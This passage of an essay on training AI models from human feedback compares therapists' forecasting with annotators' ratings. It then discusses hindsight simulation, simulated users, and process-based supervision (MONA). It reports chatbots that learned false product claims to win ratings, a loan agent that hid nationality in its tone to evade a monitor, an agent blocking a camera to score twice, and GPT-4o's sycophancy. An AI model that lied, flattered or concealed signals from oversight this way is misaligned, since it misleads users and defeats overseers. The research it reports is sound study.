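Patients who were worse at session four were about five times as likely to end up worse as patients who had changed little. But about a fifth of the 26 patients who were worse at session four later improved reliably, and a forecast of a bad outcome for all 26 would have been wrong for 17. With so few patients, the true share who improve reliably could be anywhere from about 9% to 38%. The reports their therapists received may have helped some of them improve, but 2 of 12 such patients also improved in an earlier group whose therapists received no reports.

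In Lambert's experience, clients rarely get worse before they get better. Some of the British therapists objected that patients can feel worse for a while when treatment makes them face a trauma. Lucock and colleagues accept that this may happen to a minority, perhaps more often when problems are severe. An annotator who judges a reply by how the user will feel in the next message faces the same difficulty, because the question about her parents might upset the student tonight but lead her to tell them by the end of the week.

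### Why experience doesn't fix it

People learn to forecast by finding out whether they were right, and therapists often don't find out. A client who stops coming may have recovered or given up, and without regular measurement the therapist has only an impression of how clients who keep coming are doing. Lucock and colleagues cite an argument that feedback about patients' progress is necessary but not sufficient for expertise. Annotators usually get even less feedback than therapists.

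Another cause is that people neglect base rates. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973, people judged how likely something was largely by how well it fitted a description, and paid too little attention to how common it was. The therapists in Hannan's study knew that about 8% of clients would get worse, but predicted it for only about 0.5%. Each therapist had only about 14 clients, so about one would be expected to get worse, and perhaps no particular client seemed likely to. Therapists may also want their clients to do well. Lucock and colleagues suggest this may be why therapists tended to find the reports less helpful when a patient was getting worse.

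Experts are also inconsistent. Given the same data, a clinician may give different answers depending on fatigue or the last patient, while a formula always gives the same one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl note that a statistical model of a clinician's own past judgments can predict as well as the clinician or better, because it applies the clinician's usual policy without the random variation. Similarly, a reward model learns what annotators generally prefer and applies it to every reply, which removes much of the noise in individual ratings. But it predicts their preferences, so if annotators generally overrate soothing replies, the reward model will overrate them more consistently than the annotators do.

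Experts may not notice that they forecast badly because of what Kahneman and Tversky called the illusion of validity, the unwarranted confidence people feel when the information they have fits the outcome they predict. Stuart Oskamp had already measured the effect in 1965. He gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 questions about the patient, with five options per question, so guessing would score 20%. Their accuracy was 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

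Therapists are similarly confident about their own work. In one American survey that Barkham and colleagues describe, therapists in private practice believed that 85% of their patients benefited. On average, they rated their own skill at the 80th percentile of their profession, and none rated it below the 50th. Lambert compares the 85% with improvement rates of about two-thirds in clinical trials and about one-third in routine care. However, only 26% of the therapists replied to the survey, and those who thought they were doing well were more likely to reply. In a British survey with a 15% response rate, therapists gave a lower estimate of 65% of patients benefiting.

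Experience doesn't seem to improve forecasts much either. Hannan's licensed therapists did no better than the trainees, and Grove and colleagues found that formulas had an advantage over judges regardless of the judges' experience. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience* reports that recent comparisons have generally not found better outcomes for the clients of more experienced clinicians, although outcomes measure skill at treatment rather than forecasting. A developer who pays senior clinicians to rate replies may get better judgments of whether the advice is sound, but this research gives little reason to expect better forecasts from them or to give more weight to the most confident raters.

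### What can be said for the experts

Defenders of clinical judgment can reply that Hannan's task was unusually hard, because the therapists had to name the individual clients who would get worse, and only about 1 in 14 did. A therapist might suspect that five clients are at some risk, think each will probably be fine, and so name nobody. The same therapists might have shown some knowledge if asked to rank their clients by risk. We can't tell from the study, because the three names they gave reveal very little about how they would have ranked the other clients.

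Statistical formulas also predict rare outcomes poorly. Across 102 methods of predicting suicide, from 86 studies, the high-risk group included only 44% of the people who later died by suicide. In the studies that followed a cohort of patients, 2.8% of those classed as high-risk died by suicide. Most of the methods were statistical, but ten of the samples relied on clinical judgment. The formulas appeared to do better than the clinicians, but the differences between types of method were not significant. Researchers had also tested the formulas on the same data they used to build them, which makes a formula look more accurate than it will be with new patients.

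In some fields, experts predict outcomes better than rules do. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies in which doctors and scoring systems predicted, within a day of admission, which patients would die. The doctors' diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of how well a forecast separates patients who die from those who survive, was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems, with a likely range from 1.19 to 3.08. Both were only moderately accurate. In other areas of medicine, rules for diagnosing a disease have rarely proved better than doctors' judgment, and they tend to miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. Intensive-care doctors may do better than scoring systems because they get feedback, often learning within days whether a patient has survived. They can also see things at the bedside that a scoring system leaves out.

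Meehl allowed for that kind of knowledge. In an example from his 1954 book, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accept the principle but warn that people find too many exceptions, and so lose more accuracy by overruling formulas than they gain.

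It is safer to have experts supply the observations and a formula weight them. A clinician may be good at noticing that a client has lost hope but bad at estimating how much this raises the risk of a poor outcome. An annotator could likewise score how accusing the question about the parents would sound to this student, and a formula fitted to the outcomes of many earlier conversations would determine how much an accusing tone matters. The comparisons between clinicians and formulas don't count against this use of experts, because a formula can include their observations among the facts it combines.

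### From therapists to annotators

Annotators share several of the therapists' weaknesses. They seldom get feedback, they contradict their own earlier ratings, and a reply that reads well can make them confident about its effects. They also know far less about the person than a therapist, who has heard the client's voice and can ask a follow-up question. Annotators, including clinicians who score chatbots' replies, may have only a few screens of text.

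In other respects the annotator's job is easier. An annotator only has to rank two replies, so the rarity of bad outcomes matters less than it did for Hannan's therapists. The forecast may also cover a shorter period, such as the next few messages instead of a whole course of therapy. Annotators have no personal stake in a client's progress, so they have less reason than a therapist to overlook bad news, although they may have their own preferences about how an assistant should talk.

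It is also harder to replace annotators with a formula. Researchers could build the questionnaire rule because they had session-by-session scores for 11,492 patients. To build a rule for choosing replies, developers would need conversations with measured outcomes, ideally including some in which the reply was chosen at random. Without such data, they have no formula to use, despite the finding that formulas do better than experts.

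Hannan's therapists predicted how each client would do under ordinary treatment. They weren't choosing between two things to say to a client, so their poor predictions don't prove that they would choose badly. A doctor may be unable to predict which patients will survive an illness and still know which of two drugs gives them the better chance. But the doctor usually knows this from trials that compared the outcomes of patients on each drug. Annotators have no such trials for most pairs of replies, including the two to the student.

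## The case for rating replies after their consequences are seen

Liang and colleagues want annotators to see the consequences of an assistant's replies before rating them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates what the user does after a conversation and how that turns out. Annotators then give their ratings, which are called hindsight feedback. Ordinary RLHF relies on foresight feedback, for which annotators have to guess the consequences.

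Liang and colleagues worry that a reply can influence an annotator's forecast of its consequences, a more specific objection than sceptics' main complaint that people guess badly. The annotator has little to go on except the conversation, and the assistant wrote half of it. Training on these forecasts therefore favours wording that makes good consequences seem likely.

### How a reply can raise its own rating

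Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, none of the three on sale has it, and only the shop's chatbot has the specifications. The shopper buys nothing if the chatbot tells the truth, but buys one of the televisions if the chatbot falsely claims that it has 8K. Liang and colleagues score the outcome with a measure they call true utility, which is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

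Write *s* for the relevant facts (whether the television has 8K), *d*(*a*) for the user's decision after reply *a*, and *U*(*d*, *s*) for how well that decision turns out. In simplified notation, the two values are

foresight value: *F*(*a*) = Σ *b*ₐ(*s*) · *U*(*d*(*a*), *s*)

hindsight value: *H*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *U*(*d*(*a*), *s*)

where each sum runs over the possible facts. Here *b*ₐ(*s*) is the probability that the annotator assigns to *s* after reading the reply. The other probability, *p*(*s*), comes from a world model, a program that predicts facts and events without using the conversation as evidence. The reply affects *F* through both the user's decision and the annotator's belief, but it affects *H* only through the decision. Subtracting one from the other gives

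*F*(*a*) − *H*(*a*) = Σ [*b*ₐ(*s*) − *p*(*s*)] · *U*(*d*(*a*), *s*).

If the world model is accurate, a positive difference is false hope. A reply can earn a higher foresight rating by leading to a better decision or by raising more false hope, and training rewards both. In the television example, an annotator who is 95% sure that the false claim is true expects a value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

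| Reply | Shopper's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: none has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| False: this one has 8K | Buys it | 0.90 | −1 |

Liang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. RLHF is generally vulnerable to this problem because a reward model is only a proxy for human preference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that developers estimate this proxy from limited comparisons and then optimize it as if it were the goal. More comparisons could improve the estimate, but they wouldn't help if the false claim misled every annotator.

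Goodhart's law also limits what a test of annotators can establish. Their ratings might predict outcomes fairly well before an assistant is trained but much less well afterward, because training favors replies that people overrate. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) simulates this risk. Some of its users approve of roughly what is good for them, while others approve of replies with harmful long-term consequences. The experiments can therefore test whether an assistant learns to exploit only the second group.

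Separate evidence suggests that preferences depend on beliefs about what will happen. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affected which behaviour they preferred. Someone who overrates the agent may prefer a quick route that only a very capable agent could take safely.

### Simulating the consequences

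RLHS simulates the results of advice, because letting people suffer the results of bad advice just to collect their ratings would be slow, costly and sometimes unethical. Liang and colleagues tried it on shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. For each, they collected 11,000 comparisons for training and validation, all from a language model standing in for people.

In the shopping version, a simulated user, played by Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, has one firm requirement and talks to a chatbot that has the product details. The simulated user reasons about the conversation, then buys one of three products or none. The same Llama model also acts as the world model, which supplies the result, such as whether the product has the required feature. After doing this in two shops, the simulated user picks the one with the more satisfactory service. The chatbot is then trained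 on these comparisons in the usual way. In the RLHF version, the simulated user compares the shops before learning how the purchases turned out.

A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' average utility was −0.71. Satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Training on hindsight feedback led to lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (0.18). With immediate feedback, utility was less negative (−0.51) when the training method used a fixed set of comparisons instead of repeatedly generating new replies and rewarding the best. This fits Goodhart's law, since generating more replies creates more chances to find ones that people overrate.

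The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping early. If annotators see *N* steps of consequences, the steps they miss can change the difference in value between two options by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ),

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and *r*max and *r*min are the best and worst results a single step can have. With γ = 0.9 and results between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 at *N* = 0, about 3.1 at *N* = 10 and about 0.4 at *N* = 30. For the student with the failed exams, a simulation that ended the same night might show only that the soothing reply helped her sleep. One that ran for a week might show that her parents still didn't know. The proof assumes that annotators see the real consequences, so it offers no protection against errors in a simulation.

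### Shoppers before and after they learned the truth

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. The participants were spread over ten shopping scenarios, and each used only one of the chatbots. They saw a list of products with the features hidden, received a requirement, and could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

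| | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received equally good immediate ratings, but on average, people who used the RLHF chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

For the RLHF chatbot, people's immediate ratings had no significant correlation with their utility (*p* = 0.47), probably because of its false claims. A buyer told that an unsuitable television has 8K is as pleased as one told the same about a suitable television, so the two have no reason yet to give different ratings, even though their results differ. A truthful chatbot gives good news to people who can get what they need and bad news to the rest, so their ratings reflect the outcome to some extent. For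 the RLHS chatbot, the correlation was significant (*p* = 0.0005). If the test counted each of the roughly 100 participants per chatbot once, that implies a correlation of only about 0.34, so even with the more truthful chatbot, the immediate rating was a weak guide to how well each person had done.

The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious harm, but weaker evidence that simulated hindsight would fix this. Participants saw the true product facts, not a simulation, and they usually finished in about five minutes without spending money. Language models gave all the feedback in training, so the study didn't test whether human annotators judge better after seeing simulated consequences. The harm also came from false statements about products, which annotators with the product list could have caught without hindsight. Annotators have no such list for the student, and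 neither reply to her contains a false claim to check. The two replies differ only in what they might lead to.

### Judging a question by the answer it gets

Researchers can test whether a clarifying question was worth asking by simulating the user's answer, even though the question contains no claim to check. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this in 2024 to correct a bias they suspected in annotators, a preference for complete answers that presume what the user meant. They took real Google queries for which several annotators had given acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. An assistant proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user answered the questions, the assistant replied again, and the researchers checked whether that user had received the expected answer. They chose the reply that satisfied the most users, and broke ties in favour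 of the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

They trained three small models to ask better questions, using these results as preferences. For comparison, they trained the same models on the preferences of an existing reward model, which had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that rises as a system finds more of the expected answers and falls as it gives more wrong ones.

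| Base model | Before preference training | Single replies compared | Final answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging questions by the final answers was better by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The ordinary reward model helped Llama 2 but made almost no difference to the other models, as one would expect if annotators can't easily tell how useful a question is.

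Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer directly scored only 24.3, and its choices matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The simulated users also answered every sensible question patiently, whereas some people who used the AI health coaches seem to have grown tired of an agent that kept asking.

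Wu and colleagues later looked further ahead and covered more kinds of task. For CollabLLM, they simulated up to three more exchanges after each candidate reply in document writing, programming and mathematics. In one programming example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words but gave no details. An AI judge of helpfulness rated a reply that made several assumptions and wrote the code above one that first asked about the details. The reward based on simulated exchanges was higher for the reply that asked first, because that conversation ended with working code.

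Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The only other comparison was with a version instructed to ask questions, not with a model trained on immediate rewards, so the gain could have come partly from training of any kind. In simulated tests that did include immediate rewards, rewards that accounted for later turns worked better. CollabLLM also asked clarifying questions too often. On a separate set of questions, it answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90% before training.

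An assistant can also run the simulation during the conversation instead of in training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REVOIR, in which the assistant lists what the user might mean, simulates the answer to a possible question in each case, and estimates how much the answer would improve its final action. It asks only if the improvement is worth the burden on the user. In tests on household tasks, again with language models as the users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also asked less when users could easily correct a mistake.

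### How closely simulated users match people

RLHS and CollabLLM use a language model to simulate the user's behaviour, so the annotator doesn't have to predict it. But the simulation is also a prediction, and its accuracy needs checking. Researchers published several such checks in 2026, and most found that simulated people are too easy to deal with.

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had language models continue 300 real meetings and debates, then measured how often ten behaviours common in real conversation appeared, such as misunderstandings, interruptions and evasive answers. The simulated versions contained far fewer than the real ones. When the researchers explicitly asked for these behaviours, the models produced too many, and a model trained on human conversations overused a few,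 such as repetition. An AI judge did the counting, and the two human annotators who checked its work barely agreed with each other. The conversations also had several speakers, all simulated, so they are only indirect evidence of how someone would talk to an assistant.

Customer service is a closer match. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave all their details at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake they changed course instead of objecting. Assistants succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were compared with one another. Models with stronger general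 abilities were not reliably better at playing users. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, also found that simulated users often fail to reproduce the friction of real users, and warn that evaluations based on them could be too optimistic.

Better instructions may not be enough to make simulated users write like real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried asking for brevity, repeatedly revising the instructions and providing examples of real messages, but a classifier could still easily distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones. They closed the gap only by changing the model's weights.

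For the student's conversation, the most worrying failure is that simulated users rarely leave. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Robotic?*, gave nine models a real user's first message and the chatbot's reply, and asked each model to write the user's next message or indicate that there wouldn't be one. Of the real users, 62% had stopped there, but the models continued the conversation between 87% and 99% of the time. Twelve of the researchers tried the same task and did only slightly better. Their F1 score for predicting that a conversation would end was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for random guessing and about 0.77 for predicting that every conversation would end.

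In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a model to conduct a first psychiatric interview by practising on simulated patients. They compared it with the untrained version in 60 scenarios, once with psychiatrists playing the patients and once with the patient simulator from training. The same AI grader scored both sets of interviews from 0 to 1. Training improved the score by 0.21 with the psychiatrists and by 0.34 with the simulated patients. The trained model's interviews with simulated patients were also shorter, with a median of 16 interviewer turns instead of 60.

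Training helped with both simulated patients and human actors, but the simulation was poor at predicting which scenarios would improve most. Across the 60 scenarios, the correlation between improvement with simulated patients and improvement with human actors was 0.14, with a likely range from −0.12 to 0.40. Part of the mismatch is due to chance, since each model had only one conversation per scenario with a human actor. Still, choosing between two replies to one student is more like predicting the improvement in a single scenario than predicting the average. A developer could reasonably use such a simulator to compare two assistants overall, but would have little reason to trust it for choosing between two replies.

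### Whether an inaccurate simulator is good enough

Defenders of RLHS can accept much of this and still argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. If the world model is wrong about how many televisions have 8K, it is just as wrong after a truthful reply as after a lie, so the assistant gains nothing by lying. In the formula for hindsight value, a false claim can't raise *p*(*s*).

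In the shopping simulation, feedback based on simulated consequences still led to higher utility than immediate feedback when a less accurate model predicted those consequences. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 under immediate feedback. They also checked the simulated shoppers against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The simulated shopper preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten and took the same action as people 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, though, the true rate of agreement on the better shop could be as low as about 70%.

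But removing the incentive to lie doesn't ensure that the simulator ranks honest replies correctly. In the invented example at the start, the hard question to the student had a 0.55 chance of leading her to tell her parents within a week, and the gentler one had a 0.60 chance. Suppose a quarter of students in her position would close the window after the hard question, and that 10% of those who left and 70% of those who stayed would tell their parents, which gives the 0.55. If only 5% of simulated students leave, the simulator's estimate for the hard question rises to 0.67, and training favours it although the gentler one is better.

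The argument also depends on withholding the reply from the simulator. That is easy for facts about televisions, which are the same whatever the chatbot says. But whether the student tells her parents depends largely on how she reacts to the reply, so a simulator needs the reply to predict the outcome. In the notation above, most of the forecast then depends on *d*(*a*), the user's response, which the reply can influence. An assistant could learn wording that works on the simulated student but not on a real one.

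*LOGIGEN* (2026) compares an agent trained with a simulated user whose phrasing varied little to one trained with a more varied simulator. The first agent earned higher rewards but got worse at the tasks themselves because it had adapted to its simulator's habits. The paper calls this user-simulator hacking and recommends more varied simulators.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant in the same way except for the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and the other was fine-tuned on what real users wrote to chatbots. With the role-playing simulator, the assistant trained on it improved its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Then 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred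 the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than a tie. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time over the untrained one and 57.3% of the time over the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

An inaccurate simulator can make training nearly useless even when it does no obvious harm. Role-played users can still help, since CollabLLM also used them and people liked the result. Suh and colleagues found that a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, whereas a larger fine-tuned simulator did. That suggests developers need records of real users more than a stronger model. Because participants chose the reply they preferred at each turn, the study shows that realistic simulation produces replies people like, but it doesn't show whether such simulation leaves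 them better off.

Simulating more turns produces hindsight only if the score also depends on the consequences. In one experiment in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), taking the training reward from the simulated user worked better than using a separate AI judge and took less computation. But the reward was the average of the ratings given at each turn, so a simulated student who liked being soothed could give high ratings throughout and still not tell her parents. Developers could instead ask real users to rate a conversation again later, since *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that immediate ratings can mislead when consequences are delayed.

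Hindsight feedback can also reward an assistant for leaving out information. Liang and colleagues describe a simulated shopper who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said only the $950 one met the requirement, and the shopper bought it. In training, the simulated user had learned only how the chosen product turned out. A shopper who has a suitable dishwasher and doesn't know about the cheaper one has no reason to complain. Critics of training on outcomes fear that it will encourage other strategies that users and annotators can't see.

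## The case for keeping human forecasts as the training signal

Training on outcomes can teach an assistant a strategy that runs over several messages, none of which looks wrong on its own. Suppose developers reward an assistant whenever a student like the one with the failed exams tells her parents within a week. On the first night, the assistant might ask which parent she is more afraid of, and an annotator who read that message would see only a sympathetic question. Two nights later, it might mention that universities sometimes write to families about failed courses. If she then panics and tells her parents, the reward reinforces both messages.

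Suppose annotators score each message as soon as the assistant writes it, by how much good they expect it to do. The question about her parents is then scored only on the value annotators can foresee in it. Its score doesn't rise if it makes the later scare more effective, so training doesn't reward the assistant for combining the two. People who take this view would keep human forecasts as the training signal even though experts often forecast badly. They object to RLHS because its scores depend on consequences, even simulated ones.

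### Process and outcome

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes outcome-based supervision, which rewards a system for its final results, from process-based supervision, which judges whether each step is sensible. (Ought is the organization that started the AI research assistant Elicit.) For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn from the returns on its decisions, while a process-based one would learn from what a well-informed supervisor thought of each decision in advance. Ought prefers process-based supervision partly because the results of long-range plans are difficult or impossible to collect, and partly because it expects capable systems to game any measure of results.

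*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. One language model learned to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. Another learned only from whether its final number was right. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, in 22.3% and 23.5% of problems. But among solutions with correct answers, people found mistakes in the working of 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. One solution included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number of face masks. The size of the gap is uncertain because the checkers often disagreed. If only mistakes that both checkers saw are counted, the rates are 4.8% and 7.9%.

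Mathematics is a weak test of how the two kinds of supervision differ, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect them to differ more where bad behaviour helps produce a good result, such as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

A checker can mark a step in a calculation as correct without predicting what will follow, so the mark is a quality rating. Few replies to the student are correct or incorrect in that sense. A rater who approves one has to judge where it is likely to lead, so process-based supervision of a conversation depends largely on forecasts.

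### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method for agents that act over many steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action *a*ₜ so as to maximize all its reward from then on:

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA maximizes only

*r*ₜ + *A*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

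where *r*ₜ is the immediate reward, γ again sets the weight of later steps, and *h*ₜ is the history so far. *A* is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with what comes later. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action led to. The optimization is therefore short-sighted, and any foresight has to come from the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not its later ones. The agent might still follow a bad plan for other reasons, such as a habit from earlier training, but its rewards would not encourage the plan. RLHF on single replies already works in much the same way.

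In one of the three test environments, an agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarizes a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. Another model penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Deciding by whether income exceeded expenses would be right only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

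With ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The agent had learned to signal nationality through tone. In its summary for a Welsh teacher, it wrote of a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote of very little disposable income. Changing the nationalities sharply reduced the agent's reward, confirming that its decisions depended on them. The only difference in the MONA agent's training was that the reward for the decision did not count towards the summary. That agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made no difference.

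Farquhar and colleagues then made the approval depend on the outcome again. A separate model with fixed weights made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision became the summary's approval score. The agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead, but it soon went back to signalling nationality through tone, this time to the separate model. RLHS has a similar structure, with a simulated user in place of the separate model. Farquhar and colleagues treat RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, which can happen within a single reply. For future superhuman systems, they think keeping foresight feedback and dealing with sycophancy by other means would be safer.

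The outcome measure rewarded discrimination, and with a fair measure the agent would have had nothing to hide. A supporter of hindsight could therefore blame the measure. But a fair measure requires developers to write down everything they care about, and the rule about telling her parents within a week shows how easily a reasonable measure leaves something out.

The loan experiment is also better evidence for short-sighted optimization than for human forecasts. A language model approved the summaries, and it checked only for nationality. No person gave approval during training in any of the three environments.

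### What poor foresight costs

The accuracy of the approval limits how capable a MONA agent can become. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent's choices will be optimal if the approval equals the expected outcome under the best possible continuation. An annotator who wrongly prefers the soothing reply to the student makes the assistant less useful but doesn't reward a hidden plan. MONA protects against such plans by having the annotator score each message without reference to what followed, which the annotator can do even if the forecast is poor.

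Training on human forecasts would also lose some good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that at first looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored moves in advance would have given it a low score. Training on outcomes was safe for Go because the rules define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA for tasks where nobody can measure success so reliably. They advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

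The researchers used a simple grid game to vary the overseer's foresight. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the researchers' released training runs. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent, with perfect approval, never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

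When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the MONA agent did the intended task less consistently. Letting it optimize over more steps restored much of its performance, and even with a lot of noise they could find a setting where it performed well without cheating. Optimizing over too many steps brought the cheating back. Very noisy approval also prevented cheating less well than no approval at all, so the accuracy of the approval somewhat affects safety too.

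Random noise raises the score in some situations and lowers it in others, so it is probably easier to handle than a consistent bias towards warm replies.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with a forecast learned from examples of intended and hacked behaviour. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That low rate may be due to short training rather than the imperfect forecast, since the run was about 650 times shorter than the original ones. The lack of cheating is also hard to interpret, because an agent that fails at most things has little chance to cheat. Heath makes both points and treats the result as a pilot.

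### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between its testers' judgment and users' measured reactions to a planned GPT-4o update, which it later withdrew for sycophancy. Before each launch, experienced staff test the new model by talking with it at length. According to OpenAI, some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

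The other evidence was favourable. Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared tasks, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between replies and usage. OpenAI followed the positive signals from these tests and launched the update.

The rollout finished on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. It said that the launch was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed. It also committed to blocking future launches based on judgments like theirs, even when A/B tests look good.

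The episode supports the view that people can sense a problem even when the numbers look good. But the testers had held whole conversations with the model, so they had much more to go on than a single reply, and "slightly off" is hardly a forecast. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had the same feeling about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't estimate their false positive rate.

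Supporters of hindsight can also cite the GPT‑4o case, since a thumbs-up is an immediate reaction, not a later outcome. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Defenders of forecasts see a danger in that remedy too. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that is trained to maximize total user satisfaction and gradually shifts its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Ratings of individual actions would not reward the assistant for that shift.

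### Persuasive replies and weak forecasts

The main weakness of this approach is that a reply can raise the human's forecast of its effects, whether or not training optimizes over future steps. RLHS was designed to remove this weakness. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply is rewarded in a single step. Letting the agent justify its action might help the overseer, but it also gives the agent another opportunity to persuade.

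*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a sceptical essay, predicts that explanations written for human auditors would gradually turn into subtle manipulation, and into disinformation where the auditors can't check. It also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed a version of the method, answered that making proposals look better than they are is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control. The essay largely accepts this. The answer is reasonable as a defence against catastrophe, but it offers little to the student, whose main risk is an attractive reply that doesn't help.

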